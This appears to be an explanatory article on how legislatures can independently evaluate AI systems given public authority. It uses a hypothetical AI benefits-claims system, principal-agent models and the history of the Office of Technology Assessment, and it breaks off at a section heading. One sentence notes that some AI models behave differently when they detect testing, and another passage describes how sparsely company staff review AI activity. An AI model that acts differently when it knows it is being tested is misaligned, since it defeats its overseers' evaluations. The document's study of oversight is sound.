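# Independent evaluation capacity for legislatures overseeing AI governance

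## Legislatures, their expert bodies and delegation to AI

Independent evaluation capacity is a legislature's ability to find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs without relying on the company that supplies it. Legislatures get this ability mainly from permanent expert staff, such as researchers and auditors. They need it most when they have delegated a public decision to an AI system and must later choose whether to end the delegation.

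Suppose that three years ago a legislature passed a law letting an AI system decide claims for disability benefit. The benefits agency has since let half of its claims officers go, and the law lapses in December unless members renew it. The company that built the system has reported to them that decisions take two days instead of seven weeks, that 96 per cent are correct and that few claimants appeal. The committee in charge has no other evidence. Members like the speed, but the company measured correctness by comparing the system's decisions with a sample of cases marked by its own staff. The low appeal rate could mean that the refusals were right or that refused claimants gave up.

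The legislature made a *delegation* when it passed the claims to the system, because it handed over the main part of a public decision and kept legal responsibility for it. Legislatures delegate to officials and contractors in the same sense. Voting against renewal, suspending the system or replacing it would each be a *revocation*. A *credible revocation* is one that the legislature would carry out if the system failed, and that others, including the company, expect it to carry out. The company is the *provider*, meaning whoever builds or supplies the system. An *independent evaluation* is a judgement of the system in which the provider does not control the evidence, funding, staff or publication. The company controls all four for its own report, so the report is not independent, though it may still be accurate.

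Governments have taken back delegated powers before. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, 2022) describes how elected governments gave extensive powers to central banks, regulators and courts, and sometimes tried to reclaim them, which political scientists call "de-delegation". *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats the use of AI in public administration as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully watch what it does. Officials may be unable to tell how an AI system reached its decision, and citizens may have no clear way to challenge it. The delegation may also become hard to undo, because an agency that automates loses the people who knew the work, sinks money into the new system, and often operates on terms set by outside vendors. Good early results make this worse by encouraging wider use. In the benefits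 case, the legislature keeps every legal right to revoke the delegation, but the agency may not have enough officers left to process the claims in January.

### What a legislature may have to oversee

A legislature's "AI oversight" can mean overseeing government agencies that use AI, companies that develop it, or an AI system that holds decision-making power of its own. In 2026, agencies use AI and there are bills to regulate its developers, but AI with public authority of its own is still mostly at the announcement stage.

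Brojka (2026) notes in *AI in public Procurement* that Albania's government has used AI to translate national legislation and align it with European Union law. Elsewhere, governments are exploring AI for tax processing, benefit eligibility and risk assessments in law enforcement. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate of about one billion small government transactions a year in the United Kingdom, many of them standardised enough to automate, but in May 2025 they still found that few citizens had direct experience of AI-enabled services. Overseeing an agency's use of AI is the most familiar kind of oversight for a legislature. An agency made a choice, a minister or agency head answers for it, and the government holds many of the records, though often not the model itself.

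Most legislative activity on AI concerns the regulation of AI companies. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills governing AI in 2026. That June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on the most capable models. The narrower GUARD Act would require chatbots to verify their users' ages. A legislature has no contract to cancel when it regulates these companies, because it is not acting as their customer, and it relies on what a statute compels them to disclose or what they choose to tell it.

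The best-known attempt to give an AI system public authority is also Albanian. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a virtual "minister" called Diella. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella was to manage and award all public contracts, removing humans from the bidding process to eliminate corruption. The German broadcaster DW reported that Diella later addressed parliament from a large screen, with a script that others may have written. Its role in practice looks more modest. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a system that helps to draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and check documents, while a human procurement expert reviews its recommendations at each stage before they become official.

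By that description, Diella is a government tool, despite its unusual title. The hypothetical benefits system delegates more, because no official approves each claim. But the distinction depends on practice as well as law, since an expert who approves every recommendation without reading it provides little check. To know which kind of system Albania has, its parliament would need to know how often the experts overrule Diella.

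### The expert bodies

A *legislative support body* is a permanent expert organisation that works for a legislature. The United States has several. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings, largely from existing material. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an *audit office*, a public body that has legal rights to inspect government records and accounts and usually reports to the legislature. Besides checking accounts, audit offices carry out *performance audits*, which examine whether a public programme works as intended, lawfully and at reasonable cost.

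*Technology assessment* means studying a technology's likely effects, and the policy options it leaves open, to inform lawmakers. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to do this in 1972 and abolished it in the 1990s. Since 2019, a science and technology team inside the GAO has done some of the same work. Germany kept its equivalent office, and Transformer credits that continuity for a parliamentary study of generative AI that appeared only six months after ChatGPT's launch.

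Testing institutes, which run experiments directly on AI models, are newer and generally belong to the executive. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one. The government has exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can recruit specialists. Parliament can read what the institute publishes and question ministers about it, but does not set the institute's programme of work.

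The audit office is the obvious place to start with the disability claims. Its staff could draw a random sample of refusals from the agency's files and ask experienced claims officers to decide them again without seeing the first decision. This would replace the company's 96 per cent with an independent figure. The research service could report how similar systems had fared abroad, and the budget office could estimate the cost of returning to human officers. Without access to the model, none of the three could explain why it refused one group of claimants more often than another.

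How much a legislature depends on such bodies varies with the constitution. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes in Transformer that civil servants in the ministries play a larger part in developing policy in a parliamentary system. The American system leaves Congress to write the laws, and its members and their staff are rarely specialists in science or technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, describes congressional staff who arrive knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Company briefings supply much of the knowledge they lack. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Much of Meta's and Google's lobbying money now goes on AI policy.

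Parliaments are no better placed than Congress to get independent expertise. A parliament that relies on a ministry for its expertise will, in the benefits case, be asking the department that bought the system whether the purchase was wise. The governing party's members also have a reason to hope that it was. Congress is more separate from the executive and, as Kosar points out, can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes. If it does not fund them adequately, it has to rely on people in industry who have a stake in the outcome.

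### Control by those who delegate

The republican tradition in political philosophy offers one reason why members of a legislature should be able to judge an AI system for themselves, even if the system works. It defines freedom as not living under another's uncontrolled power. Philip Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, begins with an everyday example. You spend too much on weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you ask for it and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with your plans but does not dominate you, because you set the terms of the friend's power.

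Pettit then imagines a state ruled by a committee that always decides on grounds everyone accepts as relevant. The committee still dominates the citizens, because nothing forces it to decide that way. Similarly, even if every figure in the provider's report is right, the report shows only that the system has behaved well. Members would still need to know whether anyone could make the system change if it began to behave badly.

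This argument is compatible with delegation, and *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) recommends more of it. Sitting politicians should not draw their own constituency boundaries, so an electoral commission draws them, while parliament keeps "ultimate control" at arm's length. The same reasoning applies to auditors and statisticians, and to the benefits vote, since members who championed the system three years ago are poor judges of whether it has failed.

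For Pettit, such arrangements stay democratic because people can contest them. He compares citizens to newspaper editors and government to their writers. Sometimes the editors reject or amend a piece. Often the writers, knowing the editors, censor themselves. And when a piece goes in untouched, the editors still share responsibility for it because they could have stopped it. Pettit calls this last form virtual control, and a legislature claims it when it leaves a delegation in place year after year. Virtual control requires that the result would have been different if the overseer's view had been. An editor who cannot read the copy does not meet this condition in any useful way, and neither does a legislature whose view of the system would be the same whether or not the system worked.

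Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, argues that control through contestation requires freedom of information, and that independent bodies should audit authorities whose interests conflict with their duties. An earlier chapter, *Democratic control* (2012), argues that the people's influence over government must be "unconditioned", meaning roughly that it cannot depend on the goodwill of those being controlled. A committee's influence is conditioned in this sense if the committee sees only what the AI provider agrees to show it.

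All of this concerns citizens and the state, and applying it to a legislature and its software supplier takes a further step. *Digital Domination* (2025) takes part of that step by applying republican theory to AI. It concludes that people are not free unless they can hold algorithms and their developers to account, and that existing state institutions, outpaced by the companies, do not give them the means to do so. But Pettit also wants many channels of control, including courts, the press, inspectorates and campaign groups, so citizens are not helpless when their legislature has no evaluators of its own. A refused claimant may still be able to go to a tribunal, but the tribunal considers one refusal at a time, and members of the legislature are the ones who vote on the mandate.

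Ordinary people seem to distinguish good service from control in much the same way. Wuttke and colleagues gave British respondents short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, some with human officials in charge and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed opacity, irreversible dependence or the lack of a way to challenge decisions sharply lowered both. The experiment measures readers' sense of control, so it is weak evidence about how much control anyone really has.

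### Relying on experts

A serious objection is that all this asks too much of legislators. Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, points out that people depend on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they could not reconstruct. They answer badly when asked what is in their food or how their machines work, yet they still manage to pursue their interests. A society in which everybody had to understand the reasons behind every action would get very little done. On this view, people can rely on such shortcuts if institutions make them good ones.

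Democracy then needs a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and experts and officials work out how to achieve those aims. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, says that this leaves citizens "in the driver's seat". In the benefits case, members would decide how many wrongful payments to tolerate to avoid one wrongful refusal, without needing to know how the model weighs a medical record.

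Something has to keep the experts faithful to those aims. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out the four mechanisms on which Christiano relies:

- solidarity, where experts share the outlook of the people they serve;
- overlapping understanding, where people who know part of a field can check those who know more;
- competition between experts from rival camps;
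- sanctions, such as loss of reputation or office, for those who prove incompetent or unfaithful.

Prijić-Samaržija accepts most of this but objects that it could work without citizens knowing that it did, which would amount to blind trust. Citizens need evidence that the procedure is reliable, even if they cannot understand the expertise.

Christiano conceded the point. He had originally argued that democracy is realised so long as the aims are in fact pursued. In his revised view, citizens also need a reasonable basis for confidence that this is happening, "alarm bells" when it is not, and the ability to respond. The same four mechanisms can raise the alarm, because rival experts have a strong incentive to expose a serious mistake.

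That concession brings the two philosophers closer together. Neither asks legislators to become engineers, and both could accept a legislature that relied on its audit office's judgement of a model the legislators did not understand. They still differ over what makes this reliance acceptable. Christiano cares first that the system serves the aims citizens chose, and treats confidence as completing their control. Pettit holds that even good performance is a form of domination if nobody can compel it.

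The division-of-labour argument is persuasive for medicine or car repair, where many practitioners understand the work and answer to different employers, but much less so for the disability claims. If only the provider's engineers have seen the system's logs, they have no rivals to correct them, and members have no finding to base a sanction on. Claimants might notice a fault first. But Christiano, drawing on the economist Anthony Downs, also warns that political knowledge rises with affluence and education, and that politicians listen most to people they know are paying attention. People whose disability benefit has just stopped are therefore badly placed to alert members to the fault.

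## Why a power to revoke depends on independent information

A legislature can have the legal right to end a delegation and still have little influence over whether it continues. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how differences in what people know can leave one person with the right to decide and another with effective control. The paper mainly concerns companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. It adds that a country's president really controls only a few of the decisions the executive branch makes.

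### How approval becomes automatic

The model has a *principal*, who holds formal authority, and an *agent*, who works for the principal. Here the legislature is the principal, and the company that built the disability claims system is the agent. The options for handling claims next year include renewing the system unchanged, renewing it with a human check on every refusal, and going back to claims officers. Before anyone investigates, the options look alike. For each side, at least one would be very bad, so neither would pick at random.

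Both sides then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every option is worth, and the agent has probability e. The effort required, g_P(E) for the principal and g_A(e) for the agent, rises steeply as that probability approaches 1.

If the principal learns what the options are worth, it chooses the one it likes best, which is worth B to it. If only the agent learns this, it recommends the option it likes best, which is worth b to it. The principal accepts because the recommended option is worth something to it on average, while choosing without information could be disastrous. If neither learns what the options are worth, nothing happens and both get zero.

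Two numbers between 0 and 1 measure how far the parties' interests coincide. The agent's favourite gives the principal a fraction α of B on average, and the principal's favourite gives the agent a fraction β of b. The expected payoffs are therefore:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The quantity (1 − E)e, which appears in both lines, is the probability that the agent's choice stands. The company knows its own product well, so let e be 0.9. The committee has only the company's report and a few afternoons to read it, so let E be 0.05. The company's choice then stands with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. If the committee had its own evaluators and E rose to 0.5, that probability would fall to 45 per cent without any change in the legislature's legal powers.

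Ordinary pressures keep E low. Members who oversee many agencies have less attention for each one. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal with little time left investigates only briefly or not at all. The claims law lapses in December, so a company report that arrives in late November will probably receive little scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modeling it formally, that a principal might treat lateness as a warning, since an agent whose proposal suits the principal has no reason to delay it.

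Asking the company for more information may not help much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent whom the principal can overrule volunteers information that makes the principal's own investigation easier only when β, the share of its best payoff that it expects from the principal's choice, is greater than e, the probability that the agent itself is informed. With e at 0.9, the company would have to expect the committee's choice to bring it more than 90 per cent of what it would get from its own preferred option. A company that might lose the contract expects far less. In the basic model, an agent whom nobody can overrule always gains from a better-informed principal, so a legislature may find the company most forthcoming after giving up the power to overrule it.

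AI companies are in a similar position with their own AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the companies have published about the AI models that now do much of their research and engineering. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a new model. But at Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore estimate that people review about one in a million records of AI activity, or fewer. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Companies release such figures voluntarily and irregularly, and each uses its own measures.

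### What closer checking costs

Besides requiring salaries for evaluators, checking weakens the agent's incentive to investigate. In the model, the agent's reward for a little more investigation is (1 − E)b, which shrinks as the principal's own effort to investigate, E, grows. An agent who expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to work out what to propose. Aghion and Tirole call this a loss of initiative, and it is their main argument for leaving agents alone.

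In an invented example, the best option is worth 100 to the legislature and the company's favourite is worth 60. If the legislature's effort, E, is 0.05 and the company's effort, e, is 0.9, the legislature can expect about 56, before subtracting the cost of its own investigation. Raising E to 0.5 increases that to 77 if e stays at 0.9, and the legislature would end up worse off only if e fell below about 0.2. If the company's favourite were worth 95, the same increase in E would leave the legislature worse off if e fell below about 0.76. The company's loss of initiative is therefore most serious when the two sides want nearly the same thing, which is also when checking is least necessary.

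Checking can also motivate the people being checked. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, cite Apple's designers, who often said that Steve Jobs' constant interventions motivated them, even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. In their model, the manager's investigation can catch ideas that would have hurt both the employee and the firm. This makes the employee's effort more worthwhile if the manager's and employee's interests are close enough. A company that wants its claims system to work might likewise welcome an evaluator who finds a fault before the press reports it.

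Monitoring by a committee does not demotivate the AI system itself. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an AI system has no self-interest in the usual sense, and that its results depart from what the government wants because of biased training data, errors in the model or badly defined goals. Some AI models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, which makes a test less informative, but that is a different problem from reduced effort.

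The company does respond to incentives, and it may not bother to adapt the system to rare illnesses if it expects to lose the contract anyway. Its willingness matters because the customer can make only limited changes itself. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor has already set. The customer can rewrite its instructions to the model but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that steers a model towards its developer's chosen values. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. Park's scenarios concerned business decisions, but a benefits agency that buys a commercial model would depend on its vendor in the same way.

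For disability claims, even the company's loss of initiative is probably a minor worry. Aghion and Tirole's result applies to open-ended work, where nobody can describe the right answer in advance. If both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking improves behaviour. Wrongful refusals of disability benefit mostly fall into this second category, because a statute defines who is entitled to it. An AI system that drafted policy options for a minister would be a harder case.

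A company under inspection may also work hardest on whatever the inspector can see, such as two-day decisions. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* finds this tendency in a model of government agencies, and concludes that giving the overseer more expertise would help more than forcing agencies to disclose information. That conclusion depends on agencies having no reason to hide anything, but a company whose product is failing does have a reason. To oversee such a company, the legislature would need both disclosure and people who can understand what is disclosed.

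### When the evidence justifies revocation

In the basic model, the agent's preferred option is always better than nothing, so an uninformed principal can safely approve it. A claims system that wrongly refuses thousands of people may be worse than nothing. Aghion and Tirole sketch a version called contingent delegation that fits such a system better. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can step in later, but stepping in is a heavy burden. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a president whom the legislature can remove only by impeachment. The principal intervenes when it discovers a loss large enough to justify that burden.

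How sure must members be before they step in? Let H be the cost of keeping a system that is failing, and C the cost of withdrawing one that is sound. If p is the probability that the system is failing, keeping it has an expected cost of pH and withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Withdrawal is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + H)

For the claims system, suppose H is $300 million and C is $200 million, which makes the threshold 40 per cent. Members initially estimate a 10 per cent chance that the system is failing, based on how similar systems have done. That is below the threshold, so they keep the system.

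The audit office then examines the system with a method that catches 80 per cent of failing systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 such systems, 10 are failing and the audit flags 8 of them. The other 90 are sound, and the audit flags 9. Of the 17 flagged systems, 8 are failing, so a system with an adverse finding has a 47 per cent chance of failure. That is above the threshold, so members should revoke, even though the system is slightly more likely to be sound than not.

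The audit is also worth paying for, up to $6 million per system. Without it, members keep every system, and failures cost an average of $30 million per system. With it, they withdraw 9 sound systems in every 100 and keep 2 failing ones, and these mistakes cost an average of $24 million per system. Real withdrawal decisions never come with such precise figures, and the 80 per cent figure assumes that auditors have no reason to please the company, but the same calculation shows what happens when the company controls the evidence.

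| Source of the evidence | Failing systems flagged | Sound systems flagged | Chance of failure after a bad report | Value to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 80% | 10% | 47% | $6 million |
| Company report that leaves out most real failures | 20% | 10% | 18% | None |
| Company report that leaves out three-quarters of all bad news | 20% | 2.5% | 47% | $1.5 million |

If the company holds back most signs of real failure while reports of trivial faults keep coming through, a bad report raises the chance of failure only to 18 per cent. Members would keep the system whether the report was good or bad, so the report does not help them decide. The company can work out that nothing in its own reports will lead to revocation, so the threat to revoke is not credible.

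If the company is equally likely to suppress any piece of bad news, a bad report from the company is as convincing as one from the audit, but most failures are never reported. Members who judged the company's honesty by the bad reports they received would have no reason to be suspicious.

The company can also dispute the costs instead of the evidence. If it persuades members that returning to claims officers would cost $400 million instead of $200 million, C is 4 and the threshold rises to 4/7, or 57 per cent, which is above the independent audit's 47 per cent. To justify revocation, the auditors would have to cut their false alarms from 10 per cent to below 7 per cent while catching as many failures as before. Playing down the harm has a similar effect. If members put H at 2 and C at 2, the threshold is 50 per cent.

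Some of what the company says about C may be true. Each claims officer the agency lets go makes withdrawal more expensive, which raises the amount of evidence members should want before they act. But the company may also include costs that are irrelevant to the decision, such as money already spent, which is gone whether or not members keep the system. Members cannot separate the real costs from the exaggerated ones using the company's figures.

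Lupia and McCubbins (1994) explain in *Who Controls?* that, to protect its interests, a legislature must know enough about the difference between accepting a proposal and keeping the existing policy. For simplicity, they assume that everyone already understands the existing policy. That is reasonable when an agency proposes to change a rule that people have lived with for years. In the benefits case, however, the alternative to the system is an office that no longer exists in its old form, and nobody has measured what it would cost to rebuild or how many mistakes it would make. The legislature therefore needs its own estimate of the alternative as well as of the system. One way to get it would be to leave a random share of claims with human officers throughout, which would preserve some of the officers' skills and show how often they make mistakes.

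Members can also restrict the system without scrapping it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority as the evidence changes, and bases trust on evidence that outsiders have validated instead of on the system's stated confidence. For example, the legislature could let the system approve claims but send every refusal to an officer. If this cost $50 million when the system was sound and prevented $250 million of harm when it was failing, it would be worth doing once the chance of failure exceeded about 17 per cent. Even the 18 per cent estimate from the company's selective report would then justify acting. Inexpensive partial measures make weak evidence more useful, but someone still has to estimate what they would cost.

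### Inspecting and waiting for complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided legislative oversight into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations of its goals. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating the law's purposes and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) still teaches the distinction to congressional staff. Its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add commissioning scientific studies and observing agencies in the field.

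Fire-alarm oversight appeals to legislatures because other people do most of the watching. In 2014 the press and the veterans department's inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government health facilities, and Congress investigated and passed legislation. CRS treats this as a fire alarm, but the inspector general's staff were paid to look for problems, so the case also involved some patrolling.

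People who raise alarms have their own interests, and so do companies that report on themselves. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) criticise scholars for assuming either that experts will always mislead legislators or that oversight will always stop them. They set out to derive the conditions under which legislators can learn. Their *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994) derives such conditions from a model in which an informant knows whether a proposal is better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy. The informant tells the legislature that it is better or that it is worse, truthfully or not. A verifier may then reveal the truth, with a probability that everyone knows. The legislature can also spend resources to find out directly before it accepts or rejects the proposal.

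The legislature can learn from the informant only if there is a penalty for lying, a visible action that requires some sacrifice from an informed person, some likelihood that the informant shares the legislature's goals, or a chance of verification. Any of these can help, and increasing it never hurts.

*Who Controls?* gives an example of the penalty. An informant gets $11 if the legislature rejects a proposal. If the legislature accepts, the informant gets $19 for proposal X and $24 for proposal Y. Suppose that both are bad for the legislature and that a lie costs the informant $10. Lying to get X accepted would gain the informant $8, less than the lie costs, but lying for Y would gain $13. A legislature told that the proposal is good can therefore rule out X, even though the message is a lie.

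The penalty deters lying only if someone can catch the lie. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the expected penalty falls to $5 and both lies become profitable.

The claims company does badly on most of these conditions. It wants renewal whether or not the system works. If it spends heavily on lobbying, members can infer that renewal is worth at least that much to it, but not that the system's decisions are correct. The remaining conditions, penalties and verification, both require somebody who can check the company's figures. An audit office that re-examined only some of the company's reports would still make the rest more believable, because the company would not know which ones the auditors would choose.

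Lupia and McCubbins suggest that a legislature can create a verifier by setting rival informants against each other, and expect this to work best when many informed groups care about the result. Benefit claimants are rarely such a group. *Comment on Lupia & McCubbins* (1994) distinguishes organised interests, which already understand what an agency proposes and have a reputation to protect, from unorganised ones, which must first invest in learning and have no reputation at stake. By that description, a claimant has to learn what a technical question means before answering it, while the company can answer quickly. Members also have less reason to believe the claimant, who lacks the company's recognised name.

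More basically, people can complain only about harm they can see. The veterans and their families knew that they were waiting. Suppose instead that 1,000 people with a rare illness apply for disability benefit, and that human officers would have rightly refused 200 of them, but the system refuses those 200 and 100 more. All 300 get the same letter, so the 100 who should have been paid have no way of knowing that they were wrongly refused. Some of them will appeal, but so will some of the other 200, and each appeal will look like an ordinary dispute about one person's medical evidence. People who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain, and people who heard about the refusals and never applied do not appear in the files.

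The audit office's blind re-check would expose the problem quickly, because experienced officers would overturn about one in three of these refusals. Lupia and McCubbins are right that direct monitoring takes time and gives up some of the efficiency that justified delegating, but a sample of a few hundred files is a small part of a benefits agency's work. Complaints remain a good way to find out about long delays and lost documents, which claimants notice at once, but the legislature has to send someone to check the files when the harm shows up only in the pattern across many cases.

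### Why members leave inspection to each other

Everyone in the legislature benefits from a good inspection, so each member has a reason to let someone else arrange it. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two overseers who both value an agency's project. Either can pay for an audit, and both learn the result. For some audit costs, they audit less than would be best for them jointly, even though they agree on what the agency should do.

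The audit of the claims system shows how this can happen. It is worth up to $6 million to the legislature as a whole. Suppose four committees share the benefit equally and the audit would take $2 million of one committee's staff time. A committee that paid for the audit alone would spend $2 million to gain at most $1.5 million, so none does, and the legislature loses an audit worth up to three times its cost.

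Better auditing tools do not necessarily stop overseers from leaving the work to each other. In Gailmard's model, a more effective audit can make overseers more tempted to wait for someone else's, sometimes so much that they end up worse off overall. Aghion and Tirole find a similar effect when several principals share the returns from one agent's work. The effect can reverse if investigation becomes very expensive for any one principal, because several principals who each investigate a little can then find out more than one who investigates a lot.

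Members often act for a private reward. In Gailmard's account, overseers who expose waste can also gain publicity that they do not have to share. This produces more oversight, but it presumably favours scandals that are easy to explain on television over problems such as a refusal rate that is ten points too high for one group of patients.

The evidence on how much oversight members of Congress do is mixed. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Oversight* cites a 1993 survey in which 72 per cent of members spent little or almost no time on it. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), which counts a wider range of activities, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Both could be right, since staff and a few committed members can do a great deal while most members do little. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues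 that oversight significantly changes how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. But a count of hearings and letters does not show how many of them told members something the agency would have preferred to withhold.

A permanent support body solves part of the problem, because the legislature pays for it once, collectively, and its staff inspect things as their job. But as Gailmard notes, even a report from the Government Accountability Office takes time to read and digest, especially if it is technical, and each member can leave that to someone else too. How the legislature organises itself also matters. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins compare the United States, Britain and Japan and conclude that members of the US Congress can exert considerable control over the experts to whom they delegate, while the rules in the other two countries leave most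 legislators relatively powerless.

### The example of central banks

Legislatures routinely let central banks set interest rates, though few legislatures employ economists who could match the banks' own. If they accept this, it may seem unreasonable to demand more expertise of them before they rely on an AI company.

Legislators can rely on experts they could not match, as Christiano argued, but the experts' work has to be verifiable. Central banks meet this condition well, and the claims company does not. A bank with an inflation target usually does not measure inflation itself, because a separate statistics office does. Thousands of economists in universities, private banks and other countries' central banks study the same data and readily say when they think the bank has made a mistake. They often disagree, because inflation depends on much besides interest rates, but legislators can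 hear the disagreement. The claims company makes the decisions, evaluates them itself and holds the logs that a critic would need.

Legislatures also deliberately make it hard for themselves to interfere with central banks, because they worry that members facing an election would want low interest rates at the wrong time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have handed over some formal authority as well as real authority. The legislature in the benefits case, by contrast, meant to keep the decision, so it wrote a law that lapses unless members renew it. Without independent information, it would be giving up control that it had chosen to keep.

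Some AI systems, like central banks, produce results that anyone can check. If a public agency used AI to forecast floods, river gauges would show within days whether the forecasts were right, so a legislature would need little evaluation capacity of its own to notice a failure. By contrast, if an AI system recommends keeping someone in jail until trial and the judge agrees, nobody ever sees whether that person would have come back to court. Years of normal operation would not reveal the system's mistakes about the people kept in jail, however many experts were watching, unless someone designed a study to find them.

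## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked and why it closed

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members wanted technical advice from people with no stake in the decision. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would "spend the money if the program is authorized". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the wish for independent advice mattered more to the office's creation than the period's worries about technology harming the environment.

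Members of Congress were in much the same position as the committee overseeing the disability claims system, except that the party promoting the technology was usually a government agency. During the House debate in February 1972, the Ohio Republican Charles Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, who brought most proposals for new technology to Congress and then testified about them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Peter Blair, a former OTA official who wrote a book about the office. Blair says that many people saw OTA as part of Congress's attempt to reassert itself against President Nixon.

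Congress nearly gave the president control of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The original bill put only four members of Congress on an eleven-person board and had the president appoint four public members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that people likely to be under the president's influence would outnumber the members of Congress seven to four. The House accepted Brooks' amendment to fill the board with members of Congress and passed the bill 256 to 118. After negotiations with the Senate, the Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus OTA's director as a nonvoting member.

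### From a request to a report

Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a formal assessment. A chair could also do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critique written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the most detailed description of the process that followed. Warner counts 15 stages and notes that many requests began with OTA's own staff, who suggested topics to committees. A Senate aide told Warner that the office was continually "lobbying" members to ask for studies.

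The board then decided whether to go ahead with the study. It was supposed to consider whether the technology would have marked and possibly irreversible effects, and whether OTA could add to what people already knew. In practice, its meetings averaged less than an hour and it usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation, because OTA staff and members' aides had settled any disagreements beforehand.

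A small team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, ran the study. It recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups, who were supposed to bring conflicting views. A panel on the disability claims system might have included the company's engineers, claims officers and a lawyer for refused claimants. Panels usually met three times to criticise the work but did not vote on the conclusions. Warner wanted to let panels veto reports they thought biased, but this would also have let a member from industry try to block a report they disliked.

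Outside contractors in universities and industry did large parts of the research. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might comment on a draft, and the team decided which criticisms to accept. The team had to give the director a list of the main criticisms and its responses, and the board saw the same list before it approved the report for release. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* reports that nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in the office's panels and workshops. Blair warned in an essay for the office that nobody could reduce this kind of work to a formula, and the office varied its methods from study to study.

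The finished report set out policy options, with arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one. This is close to Christiano's division of labour. Representative George Brown, who sat on OTA's board, called presenting every point of view "both a strength and a weakness" and said OTA should at least be able to say which option was best (Reppert 1988, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*).

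In just over two decades, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers, memoranda and other documents. Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal 1985, and its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. A full assessment typically took 18 months to two years, and Warner put the average cost in 1984 at $500,000.

Members of Congress took most of a decade to trust OTA's results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes an office in trouble by 1977. Its first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of topics OTA itself considered important, and lasted about a year. John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, won members back by answering the questions committees asked,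 while the board stopped taking part in hiring and choosing panels. OTA's work became more independent of individual members, but the office gave up most of its freedom to raise problems no committee had asked about.

### Its legal powers and the ban on laboratories

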